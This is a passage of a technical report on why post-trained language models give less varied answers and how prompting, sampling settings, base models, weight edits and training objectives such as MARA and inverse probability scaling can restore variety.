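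Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from two options could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training.

The experiment used deliberately one-sided training, and Dierking and colleagues say it is not meant to describe deployed assistants, whose training combines many aims. The good results from list prompts suggest that commercial assistants can still produce many alternatives on request. But a prompt is not guaranteed to restore variety, because the experiment shows that training that narrows a model's usual answers can also make it less responsive to requests for different ones.

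### What a user would have to know and do

Users can benefit from any of this only if they suspect there is something to gain and recognize which requests allow many good answers. Asking for variety on a question with one right answer makes errors more likely, as Jain and colleagues found with general instructions to vary the response.

For an open-ended request, the simplest method is to ask for a list of short ideas, choose one and ask the model to develop it. A parent could ask for ten one-line plots for a bedtime story. Picking the first plot would lose much of the benefit, since other parents may get the same list. Picking a favourite or rolling a die would spread the choices out across parents. Personal details, such as the child's favourite animal, also make the prompt differ from other people's.

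In verbalized sampling, the probabilities a user asks for are supposed to show how often each answer would come up. They don't show the chance that an answer is right, since a common answer can be wrong. Models are also poor at judging their own accuracy. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models mostly stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were often overconfident.

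None of this takes technical skill, but the user has to read several answers, judge them and send another message, and many people just take the first reply. A prompt therefore helps people who already want alternatives more than people who don't know there are any.

An app could instead ask the model for a list in the background, pick one item with a random-number generator, and show only the finished answer. Users would get more varied answers without changing how they write prompts. The company would have to pay for the extra text, recognize which requests are open-ended, and accept that some users would get a worse idea than the best one on the list.

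## Can sampling settings bring the variety back?

Sampling settings change how software draws tokens from a model's probabilities, whereas a different prompt changes the probabilities themselves. Developers have long raised the temperature to get more varied text. Training concentrates probability on a few answers and a high temperature spreads it out, so raising the temperature looks like a simple way to undo the effect of training.

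### How temperature works

If a model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws that token with probability

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "A good pet for a child is a" and only three tokens are possible, one of them a mistake.

| Token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
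| dog | 95.3% | 81% | 63.2% |
| cat | 4.7% | 18% | 29.8% |
| spoon | 0.01% | 1% | 7.0% |

At temperature 2, the model suggests cats much more often, as someone looking for variety would want, but the spoon also becomes seven times as common. Temperatures above 1 always give the largest proportional boost to the least likely tokens, whether they are good ideas or errors.

Real vocabularies make this worse, because they contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, and at most points in a text nearly all of them would be wrong. Suppose the one right token has a probability of 99.99%. If a single wrong token has the remaining 0.01%, temperature 2 raises the chance of an error to 1%. If 100 wrong tokens share that 0.01% equally, temperature 2 raises it to 9%.

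### Rules for cutting unlikely tokens

Software can remove the unlikely tokens before each draw and rescale the rest so that they add up to 100%. There are three common rules:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p starts with the most likely token and adds others in order until their probabilities reach a total of p.
- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a certain fraction as likely as the most likely one.

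In the pet example at temperature 2, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.9 both remove the spoon. The model then suggests a dog 68% of the time and a cat 32%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps the spoon, because 7% is more than a tenth of 63%, but a fraction of 0.2 removes it. These rules can only remove options, so they add no variety themselves, but they make a high temperature less risky.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, point out that each rule rests on an assumption. Top-k works well if the number of good tokens is about the same at every point in a text, top-p if the good tokens always have about the same total probability, and min-p if every good token is always at least a fixed fraction as likely as the top token. But "The capital of France is" has one good continuation, while "Once upon a time there was a" has hundreds. With k = 2,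 top-k keeps a wrong token in the first case and drops almost every good one in the second.

Min-p is the newest of the three rules, and researchers disagree about its benefits. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) introduced min-p and reported that it produces creative and coherent text at high temperatures, with better quality and diversity than the older rules. Rylan Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan and Yegor Denisov-Blanch disputed this in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025). They reanalysed the original human ratings and found that min-p did no better than the older rules on quality or diversity. Its advantage on benchmarks also disappeared when they gave every rule the same amount of tuning.

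### Temperature as the inverse of training

The case for temperature is strongest if typicality bias caused the loss of variety, because that bias raises the reference model's probabilities to a power γ greater than 1. If software could apply a temperature of γ to whole answers, it would take the matching root:

$$\pi^*(y)^{1/\gamma} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\gamma\beta}\right)$$

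The reference probabilities are back to their original values. In the earlier example with γ = 3, the probabilities of the three equally good jokes would go from 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4% back to 60%, 30% and 10%.

However, at temperature 3 the real quality of the answers also counts for only a third as much in the exponent. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to give a good answer and a bad one, and training made the good one 1,000 times as likely as the bad one. At that temperature, the odds fall to the cube root of 1,000, or 10 to 1. About one user in 11 would then get the bad answer, up from about one in 1,000.

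How much this matters depends on how strongly training suppressed the bad answers. In the vegetarian dinner example, the model trained with β = 0.001 almost always suggested soup. Its reference model had suggested all four dinners equally often, so sampling whole answers at temperature 100 would have the same effect as training with β = 0.1. The model would suggest risotto and curry again, while chicken pie would stay extremely rare. Temperature works this well only because the example's rewards for good and bad dinners are so far apart.

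### One token at a time

No ordinary sampling setting works on whole answers. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of an answer at a whole-answer temperature $T$ as

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

The sum covers every possible text, so software can't calculate it exactly. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, which can give quite a different result.

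Suppose half of a model's replies give the same soup recipe, and the other half begin with "Curry" and continue with one of ten equally likely recipes. Applying a temperature of 2 to whole answers cuts the share of soup to 24%, because it shifts probability from the soup to the ten curries, each of which was less likely. Applying the same temperature to each token leaves soup at 50%, because the first choice was already even and the adjustment ignores how many recipes follow it.

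Errors also accumulate. If each token in a 200-token answer has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, 98% of answers contain no wrong token. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 1%, only 13% do. A wrong token also becomes part of the text that the model continues, so an early error can spoil the rest of the answer. Ordinary temperature sampling carries this risk at every token, including those that merely finish a word, although perhaps only a few tokens determine what a story is about.

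### What a higher temperature fails to recover

A high temperature makes text less predictable, but the added variety may not be good answers. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both precision, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible, and recall, the share of all plausible outputs that the model covers. Unlike many measures of diversity, recall does not rise when a model produces more nonsense.

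Verine and colleagues' mathematical analysis predicts that lowering the temperature improves precision, while raising it may increase recall at first but eventually reduces it. This is because, as in the spoon example, good tokens are a small part of the vocabulary. To estimate how small, they counted the tokens that made up the top 90% of a strong model's probability. These tokens averaged 0.03% of the vocabulary for competitive programming problems and about 4% for stories.

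The researchers then ran Llama 3.1 assistants on 165 programming problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. They used pass@1 as precision and the gap between pass@100 and pass@1 as recall. Lowering the temperature generally raised precision and reduced recall. Raising it brought little or no gain in recall before recall began to fall. They saw the same pattern in stories from a small Olmo model. Recall clearly improved at first only in a simple multiplication task, and there too it eventually fell to zero.

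The recall measure for programming can fall even when a model still solves the same problems within 100 attempts, because it measures the gap between success within 100 attempts and success on a single attempt. That gap shrinks as single attempts become more reliable, so the drop in recall at low temperatures may be partly an artefact. But this flaw makes the result for high temperatures more convincing. When single attempts get worse, the gap should widen unless the model also solves fewer problems within 100 attempts. It hardly widened, so the extra randomness probably did not help the models find solutions they had been missing.

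Temperature is therefore better at removing variety than at adding it. Verine and colleagues conclude that developers should train a model for broad coverage and then lower the temperature when they need precision.

### Good tokens ranked below bad ones

When asked to name a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". Banayeeanzade and colleagues investigated why models leave out other good answers. A model might rank them below bad answers, or rank them correctly but give them too little probability. The researchers tested 14 models for both problems.

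To test the ranking, they took an unfinished text and listed the possible next tokens from most to least likely. For each token, they added it to the unfinished text, had the model finish the text with its most likely continuation, and asked a judge model whether the result was valid. If every good token came before every bad one, a rule could keep all the good ones and nothing else. The researchers call this order calibration.

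When Qwen3.5-35B wrote a story, bad tokens appeared near the top of the ranking, while good ones kept turning up far down a list of 80,000. Any cutoff therefore either let in errors or lost good continuations. The problem got worse over the next two tokens. Small losses also multiply over a whole answer. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of 20 points, only about 1% of the good answers remain possible.

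Larger models did only slightly better, and not consistently. Across Qwen, Llama and Olmo models of nine sizes, a cutoff at which 80% of the retained tokens were valid still discarded most of the good continuations.

The researchers then compared the usual rules with an "oracle", which chose the first two tokens only from those the judge had marked as valid and sampled the rest of the answer normally. For the usual rules, they tried many temperatures and cut-offs and reported the most varied results in which at least 80% of answers were valid.

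| Method | Semantic diversity (embedding score) |
|---|---|
| No cutting | 0.25 |
| Top-p | 0.25 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Oracle | 0.40 |

Better choices for two tokens added more variety than any of the sampling rules, so the models could produce valid alternatives that ordinary sampling seldom reached. Min-p beat top-p but not top-k, the simplest rule, which gives some support to min-p's critics. But the ranking is uncertain because the scores varied by 0.11 to 0.15 around these averages.

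The method has weaknesses. A judge model decided what was valid, and a strange token could pass if the generating model wrote a sensible sentence around it. Some of the low-ranked tokens that passed may be oddities of this kind, which few users would miss.

### Too much probability at the top

Even a perfect ranking of tokens would not be enough to bring the variety back. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that probability usually falls steeply over the few top-ranked tokens and then trails off slowly. When this shape doesn't match the spread of good answers, they call it a failure of shape calibration.

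In a simple example, an answer requires ten token choices with two good options each, so there are 1,024 good answers. The two good tokens always rank first, and each token is less likely than the one ranked above it by the same factor, which temperature controls. If the temperature is low enough for 99% of answers to be valid, the second good token gets only about 3% of the valid probability at each choice, and the effective number of good answers is about four. If the developer accepts errors in 20% of answers, the number rises to 47, still less than 5% of the total. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the share of good answers that a model effectively uses shrinks exponentially with the number of choices.

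Researchers tested the prediction by asking Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model for sequences of random digits, where every valid sequence should be equally likely. Keeping the output valid meant losing more variety as the sequences grew from two digits to four. Raising the temperature produced more of the rare sequences, but also more invalid output.

A test in which Llama 3.1 8B named US states had a more hopeful result. The researchers gave a sampling rule the number of valid tokens at each step. With the right temperature, the model named only real states and named them all equally often. It had already ranked the right tokens first, and the ordinary rules had failed because they cut the list in the wrong place. The extra information was not enough for random digits.

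The result for states qualifies the paper's broader claim that no rule that keeps only top-ranked tokens can effectively recover diversity. Such a rule can work when the ranking is good and the right cutoff is known. The cutoff can be known for US states, because there are 50 of them, but not for a story, because the good ways to continue it can't be counted. The paper also treats all valid answers as equally desirable, which is reasonable for picking a random state but not for giving medical advice.

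### Choosing answers that differ

Temperature has another limitation when a user wants several ideas. The software draws each answer without taking the others into account, so nothing stops two draws from giving the same idea. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, from November 2026, proposes choosing the answers as a set. The method, called PoolDPP, has three steps:

1. Generate a large pool of answers with ordinary sampling.
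2. Represent each answer as an arrow whose direction stands for its meaning and whose length stands for its quality.
3. Choose a small set of answers whose arrows are long and point in different directions.

Quality here means the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, adjusted by a temperature. This gets around the impossible sum over all texts, because the software only has to compare answers that are already in the pool. For two answers with qualities $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ and similarity $s$, the chance of choosing the pair is proportional to

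$$\kappa_1 \kappa_2 (1 - s^2)$$

The four suggestions for a rainy Sunday are three film ideas and baking bread. If the film ideas have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0.2 to baking bread, and all four suggestions are equally good, this method is 2.7 times as likely to choose a given film idea with the bread as it is to choose two given film ideas. It includes the bread in 73% of pairs, compared with 50% when pairs are chosen at random.

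The paper reports a better balance of quality and diversity on open-ended text. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, PoolDPP made the chosen solutions more varied, while the chance that at least one was correct stayed within one percentage point. The paper also proves that the choices get closer to the ideal as the pool grows.

PoolDPP cannot return an answer that never entered the pool. If a collapsed model suggests risotto once in 22,000 requests, a pool of a few hundred answers will almost certainly contain only soup. The method also needs many sampled answers for every few it returns, and it needs each answer's probability, which commercial services may not provide. Because it uses the model's probability as a measure of quality, any typicality bias in the model also affects which answers it selects. It is most useful when ordinary sampling already finds good alternatives but keeps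 repeating the common answers.

### Who can still change these settings?

Consumer chat apps generally don't let users change the temperature. Sampling settings are meant for developers, who send requests to a model through a company's programming interface (API), and some companies now restrict the settings there too.

Anthropic stopped accepting custom sampling settings in April 2026, starting with Claude Opus 4.7. According to its migration guide for Claude Opus 5, any request to Opus 4.7 or a later model returns an error if it sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. The same applies to Claude Sonnet 5. The guide recommends steering the model with prompts instead. It also notes that temperature 0, which some developers had used to get identical answers, never guaranteed them. The guide gives no reason for the change.

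The restriction also applies to newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, for models released in November 2026, tells developers to leave out all three settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the settings can also cause errors with Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Some older models are less restricted. A November note refers to Claude Sonnet 4.6 requests with non-default values, so that model apparently still accepts them. AWS's *Request and Response*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, says Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts either temperature or top-p, but not both.

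Some services ignore the three settings instead of returning an error. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, does this for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A developer could therefore change the temperature there, see no error and wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect on the model's variety.

Claude users lost little variety from the change, because temperature, top-p and top-k could not make Claude's output more varied than it was by default. Anthropic's API reference from May 2026 gives a temperature range of 0 to 1, with 1 as the default, so developers could sharpen Claude's probabilities but not flatten them. Top-p and top-k only remove options. The change mainly affects developers who used these settings to make answers more consistent.

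Developers using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, could set temperature and top-p only when reasoning was turned off.

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* lists temperature as an adjustable setting, along with a "seed", a number that developers can fix to make repeated answers more alike, though Google does not guarantee identical ones. The page also describes a presence penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in a text, and says that this produces more diverse content. The penalty works only within a single answer and does not take earlier requests into account, so it cannot stop a model from giving many parents the same bedtime story.

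Developers who can still raise the temperature can combine a higher setting with a prompt that asks for a list, as in verbalized sampling. People who run a model on their own computers can use any temperature or cutting rule that their software supports, whatever the model's developer recommends.

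## Can open weights bring the variety back?

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware, examine its calculations and alter the weights, as well as change its temperature. Some developers also publish the base model, which has not lost any variety to post-training.

### What the download contains

Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights but not the training code or data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 base-model releases against a fixed list of criteria. None of the 27 open-weight releases met the criteria for sharing training code or for making the training data replicable, while all 14 of the more fully open releases met both. So outsiders can train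 an open-weight model further, but they usually cannot rebuild it from scratch with different training choices.

People who have a model's weights can freely choose sampling settings and access its internal states, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing a token. The licence determines what they may do with altered weights. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence for its V4 models from 2026. Moonshot AI's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 requires the makers of very large commercial products based on that model to display its name, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

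Open weights do not by themselves make a model's answers more varied, because a downloaded assistant keeps any loss of variety caused by its training. Anyone can download Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, yet in tests by d'Aliberti and colleagues it was among the leading models that kept repeating the same correct solutions. Springer and colleagues found that the more closely a model fitted its SFT examples, the less varied its output was, and that adding more examples reduced variety further.

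### Which releases include a base model?

DeepSeek published base versions of both V4 models, which have 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced base versions of Mistral Large 3 and the three small Ministral 3 models, and the Allen Institute published one for Olmo 3. The European Open Source AI Index, updated in August 2026, also lists the base models used to build Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS.

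Other developers publish only the finished assistant. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two open-weight reasoning models. The newsletter Turing Post reported that, as far as it understood, OpenAI had not released their base models. Alibaba released base versions of its Qwen2.5 models, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* notes that no base version of the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B was available when Moonshot ran its comparisons.

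What a developer releases can also change from one model to the next. Moonshot AI offered a base model, *Kimi-K2-Base*, for download in 2025, but the page for its July 2026 model, *Kimi K3*, describes only a finished model that always reasons before it answers. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4*, from March 2026, likewise appears to offer only an assistant with built-in reasoning.

### How people use a base model

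A base model only continues text, so someone who types "Suggest a vegetarian dinner" may get a list of further requests, as if from a book of writing exercises. Users get better results by writing the start of a document that would naturally contain the answer, such as "Our readers' favourite vegetarian dinners: 1." Springer and colleagues got stories from base models this way, by supplying the opening words.

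Base models produce more varied text, but it is usually much worse. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot test that drew ten answers to each open-ended request from the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 8B. The base model gave 8.13 different answers on average and the assistant 2.58, but a reward model scored the base model's answers 1.28 on average and the assistant's 7.62. Springer and colleagues also describe many base-model outputs as poor or off topic.

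The loss in accuracy depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, DeepSeek reports 73.5% for the base version of V4 Pro, given five solved examples before each question. The finished model scored 82.9% without written reasoning and 87.5% with the most reasoning it allows. On short factual questions, the base model scored 55.2% after 25 solved examples, compared with 45.0% for the finished model without reasoning and 57.9% with the most reasoning. The prompts probably differed, so the comparison is rough, but the base model evidently contains a great deal of knowledge. It is hard to get proper answers from it without a carefully prepared document.

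A base model lacks the post-training that teaches an assistant to decline dangerous requests and warn about risks. A parent who lets one continue a bedtime story has little assurance that the story will stay suitable for a child. This is a strong reason not to give lay users a base model directly, and it also matters for methods that mix a base model with an assistant.

### Two models write one answer

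Wang and colleagues combined the two in a method called BACo, for base-aligned collaboration. At each step, a rule called a router decides which model writes the next token. If $w$ is 1 when the router picks the base model and 0 otherwise, the next token comes from

$$P(y_t) = w\,P_{\text{base}}(y_t) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{assistant}}(y_t)$$

where both models see the whole text so far. The best router in their tests worked as follows:

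1. If the assistant's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the assistant writes it.
2. Otherwise, if the base model gives its own most likely token a probability below a threshold γ, the base model writes the next token.
3. In all other cases, the assistant writes it.
4. The models change places only between words, so that they do not produce half a word each.

Suppose γ is 0.2. After "Once upon a", the base model might give "time" a probability of 97%, so the assistant would write that word. After "there lived a young", many characters could follow, and the base model's most likely token might have a probability of only 8%. This is below γ, so the base model would supply the character, and the assistant would help build a coherent story around it. Raising γ makes the base model write more of the text. In the experiments, the base model contributed most near the beginning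 of an answer, where a different choice can change the rest of it.

The researchers tested the method mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using requests, conversations and stories. They varied each method's settings and plotted diversity against quality for 22 pairs of measures. "Coverage" in the table is the average area under these curves. The other columns show how many of the best trade-offs overall came from each method. Nudging is an earlier method in which an assistant occasionally inserts tokens into a base model's text.

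| Method | Coverage | Best trade-offs, wording | Best trade-offs, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.098 | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| Assistant alone | 0.186 | 49.0% | 29.2% |
| Nudging | 0.261 | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| BACo | 0.403 | 24.9% | 40.5% |

Wang and colleagues report that BACo jointly improved diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest rival methods. The assistant alone still scored highest on variety of wording, which they attribute to high temperatures that produced long, poor texts full of unusual words. BACo led in variety of meaning, which is more useful.

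The choice of router seems to matter less than mixing the models at all. On requests from *NoveltyBench*, switching at random gave a coverage of 0.451, compared with 0.474 for the best router, although it found far fewer of the best trade-offs in meaning. Pairing two assistants, instead of an assistant and its base model, reduced coverage to 0.014. The method therefore depends on the developer having released a base model.

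The gain seems to carry over to a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but much of the repetition remains. At the same quality as min-p sampling, 15% of BACo's results had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p. This is a strict threshold, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that even metaphors expressing different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7.

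Four expert raters also preferred BACo. They rated its answers to the *NoveltyBench* requests 4.04 out of 5 for quality, against 2.83 for the assistant, and found its sets of answers more diverse in 79% of comparisons. On requests from real conversations, the gaps were smaller, at 3.83 against 3.44 for quality and 64% for diversity. But the assistant's answers scored 5.93 on the reward model in this comparison, well below the 7.62 from the pilot test. Some of the requests were different, but the researchers may also have raised the assistant's temperature to match BACo's quality. If so, raters might not prefer BACo to an assistant with ordinary settings.

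BACo also has practical drawbacks. It requires running two models for each answer, and a high γ makes answers more likely to stop too early. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting these cut-off answers by their length and generating them again. They also warn that more varied output could include more harmful output, and recommend the usual content filters. They designed the method for open-ended writing, not for medical advice or other areas where safety is critical.

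### Putting base-model layers back

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* proposes replacing some of an assistant's layers with the corresponding layers of its base model. This produces a single hybrid model that costs no more to run than the original. The method needs no further training, only a search for the right layers:

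1. Replace a block of consecutive layers in the assistant with the base model's versions.
2. Ask the hybrid for a random digit or letter within a given range, using 40 different prompts.
3. Record how much probability it gives to valid characters, and how evenly it spreads that probability among them.
4. Repeat this for every possible block, discard hybrids with less than 90% of the assistant's validity, and keep the one with the most even spread.

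The search took 30 minutes to an hour on one graphics processor. It selected six layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 in Qwen2.5 7B and 11 in Gemma 2 9B. On this simple task, some hybrids were both more valid and more varied than the original assistants, so the assistants could have been more reliable without losing as much variety.

The layers chosen using random digits also worked for other tasks. Across poems, stories and jokes, semantic diversity rose by an average of 42.5%, while quality scores from a judge model fell by 2.1%. On questions with many right answers, the hybrids produced 169.5% more of those answers, and the share of correct responses fell by 1.8%. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the stack had little effect, and restoring them at the end could sharply reduce accuracy, especially in Qwen. Averaging all of the assistant's weights with the base model's also worked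 less well, raising diversity in creative writing by 27.3% and lowering quality by 6.0%.

These percentages are relative to the assistant, so they do not measure how much of the lost variety the hybrid recovered. If an assistant's stories had a mean distance of 0.20 and its base model's had 0.50, a 42.5% rise would put the hybrid at 0.285, recovering only 28% of the loss.

The hybrids also solved more school maths problems than the assistants at every number of attempts from one to 64. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used only problems that the assistant had failed when it always chose the most likely token, and almost any altered model would have an advantage on those problems. The tests of writing and factual lists do not have this flaw. But none of the three kinds of test checks whether a hybrid still handles dangerous requests as the assistant did, which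 a company would need to know before using one in a product.

### Strengthening weights linked to creativity

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, changed an assistant's weights without using a base model. This makes their method suitable for models such as gpt-oss, whose developers release only the finished version. It has three steps:

1. Give the assistant prompts that call for creativity, such as "Surprise me", and others that do not, such as "Be precise". For each weight, multiply its size by the strength of the signal that reaches it, and add up the results over all the tokens in each set of prompts.
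2. Select the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the others.
3. Multiply each selected weight by $1 + \alpha$, where α sets the strength of the change.

The researchers compared this with activation steering, which changes the model's internal states but not its weights. They collected answers to a creativity test and subtracted the average internal state for the worst quarter from the average for the best quarter. They then added the difference to the model's internal states as it generated new text. Activation steering therefore needs scored examples, while CreativityNeuro needs only the two sets of prompts.

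In the creativity test, assistants have to list ten words that are as unrelated to one another as possible. Six Llama, Qwen and Phi assistants, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, often gave the same words, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common in all three families. The researchers also asked them for unusual uses of everyday objects and ideas for game-show challenges. The table shows how repetitive the answers were, expressed as the change in similarity from the unaltered assistants.

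| Measure | Unaltered | Activation steering | CreativityNeuro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all words taken by a model's ten most frequent | 25.5% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Similarity of uses for an object | baseline | −6.6% | −2.4% |
| Similarity of game-show challenges | baseline | −3.0% | −5.5% |

CreativityNeuro cut the share of the ten most frequent words by 10.2 percentage points, and activation steering cut it by 6.6. These figures are probably inflated, because the researchers chose the settings for each model by its results on the same word test. On the two other tasks, which are closer to what users ask for, both methods reduced similarity only slightly.

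In ratings by 720 online participants, CreativityNeuro's answers scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher for originality on both tasks, and its uses for objects also scored higher for surprise. Activation steering did not reliably improve the ratings. However, the more original uses were less useful. One answer proposed turning a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages and gluing in strips of wood. Raters found it very original and surprising but scored it below average for utility.

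CreativityNeuro also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by an average of 3.1 points. When the researchers tried to protect the weights that mattered most for MMLU, accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. They conclude that the models use some of the same weights for creativity and factual knowledge, though they acknowledge that their way of ranking weights may explain the result instead. A developer could avoid the loss by using the altered model for brainstorming and the original for factual questions.

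### Who can use these methods

Researchers benefit most directly, because they can compare a model before and after post-training and change one part at a time. Layer restoration works, for example, which is evidence that the other answers still exist in the base model's layers and that post-training has not affected every layer equally. Developers of specialized tools can also benefit. The maker of a story-writing app could run a hybrid model at the same cost as the original assistant, or use BACo and let writers adjust γ with a slider, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

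Few lay users could do any of this themselves. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison. Mistral AI says a compressed version of Mistral Large 3 needs a server with eight data-centre processors. Its Ministral models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, are meant for local use, but a user would still have to find the right layers or install software that runs two models together.

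Most of the successful tests used models of about this smaller size. An app built on one of them might offer more plots than a leading commercial assistant but write each story less well, and nobody has shown that users would prefer it. Companies that keep their weights private have base models too, so they could apply the same methods to their best assistants. But they would have to pay for a second model or check a hybrid for new errors and unsafe answers.

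## Can a model be trained to be both reliable and varied?

A developer who controls a model's training can try to prevent the loss of variety instead of repairing the finished model. This would help even parents who ask for a bedtime story and accept the first one, because different parents would get different stories without special prompts. Researchers have tried changing the training objective, the answers that training favours, and the cues a model receives or writes before it answers.

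### Making good answers equally likely

With the usual KL penalty, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. GX-Chen and colleagues use this formula in reverse: they choose the distribution they want and work out which rewards would produce it. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), has four steps:

1. Sample a batch of answers and call an answer good if its reward reaches a threshold τ.
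2. Choose as the anchor, $z$, the good answer that the reference model considers most likely.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer $y$ with $R(z) + \beta\,(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$.
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

Putting the new reward into the formula gives, for any good answer,

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(z)}{\beta} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

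$$= \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(z)}{\beta}\right)$$

The probability no longer depends on the answer $y$, so all good answers are equally likely. In the earlier geometry example, ordinary RLVR left algebra 15 times as common as a diagram. MARA raises the reward for the diagram by $\beta \log 15$, which is only 0.0027 at β = 0.001. The best possible model then uses each method half the time.

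One drawback of MARA is that it ignores differences in quality above the threshold τ. If 98% of a model's soup recipes work and 92% of its curries do, and both clear the threshold, the two become equally likely. By choosing τ, the developer decides how much reliability to give up for variety. MARA also equalizes the probabilities of individual texts rather than of the ideas they express. If the model can word a soup recipe in a thousand good ways and a curry recipe in ten, it will still suggest soup 100 times as often.

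In the experiment where a small model had to pick 1 or 2, ordinary training nearly always produced a model that gave only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs produced models that gave both numbers about equally often and were just as accurate. The results were less clear for Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers trained on requests from real conversations and tested on a separate, curated set of prompts. The baseline in the table is RLOO, the reinforcement learning method that the researchers added MARA to. Quality is the score from a reward model that they did not use in training.

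| Version | Different answers per prompt | Semantic diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA with forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say on their project page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. Quality did rise, but the gain in diversity depends on the measure. The count of different answers has a margin of error of about 0.25, so only the forward KL version of MARA clearly beat RLOO on that measure. The embedding measure stayed below its starting value in both versions.

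### Paying less for common answers

During training, a common answer gets more reinforcement simply because the model samples it more often. Sinha and colleagues address this with inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the current group. Suppose a model makes 16 dinner suggestions: 12 soups, three risottos and one chicken pie. If the original reward is 1 for each soup or risotto and 0 for the pie, scaling gives each soup 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each risotto 5.33, while the pie still gets 0. A minimum share, ε, keeps the reward for very rare answers from becoming enormous.

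Without a KL penalty, the ratio between two answers now changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (r_i - r_j) - (p_i - p_j)\sum_k r_k$$

When two answers have equal rewards, the first bracket is zero and the second makes their probabilities more equal. Training converges when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, so soup, risotto and curry each get a third. This works well when answers are either right or wrong. Graded scores could bring errors back. For example, if a reward model gave the chicken pie 0.5 for being tasty, the language model would keep suggesting it to vegetarians 14% of the time.

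The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which they could list every valid answer. The table shows the share of valid answers that the trained models found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams that fit experimental results | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 61% |

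Much of the gain probably comes from variety rather than from fewer mistakes, because the GRPO model soon stopped finding new answers as it took more samples, while the other model kept finding them. The method is sensitive to its settings. On the causal puzzles, groups of four answers brought the share to only 18%, while groups of 16 brought it to between 33% and 44%, depending on ε.

Sinha and colleagues warn that the estimated shares become unreliable when there are many possible outcomes. Stories are an extreme case because 16 stories are normally 16 different texts, each with a share of one sixteenth. The scaling would therefore change nothing unless another program first grouped the stories by plot.

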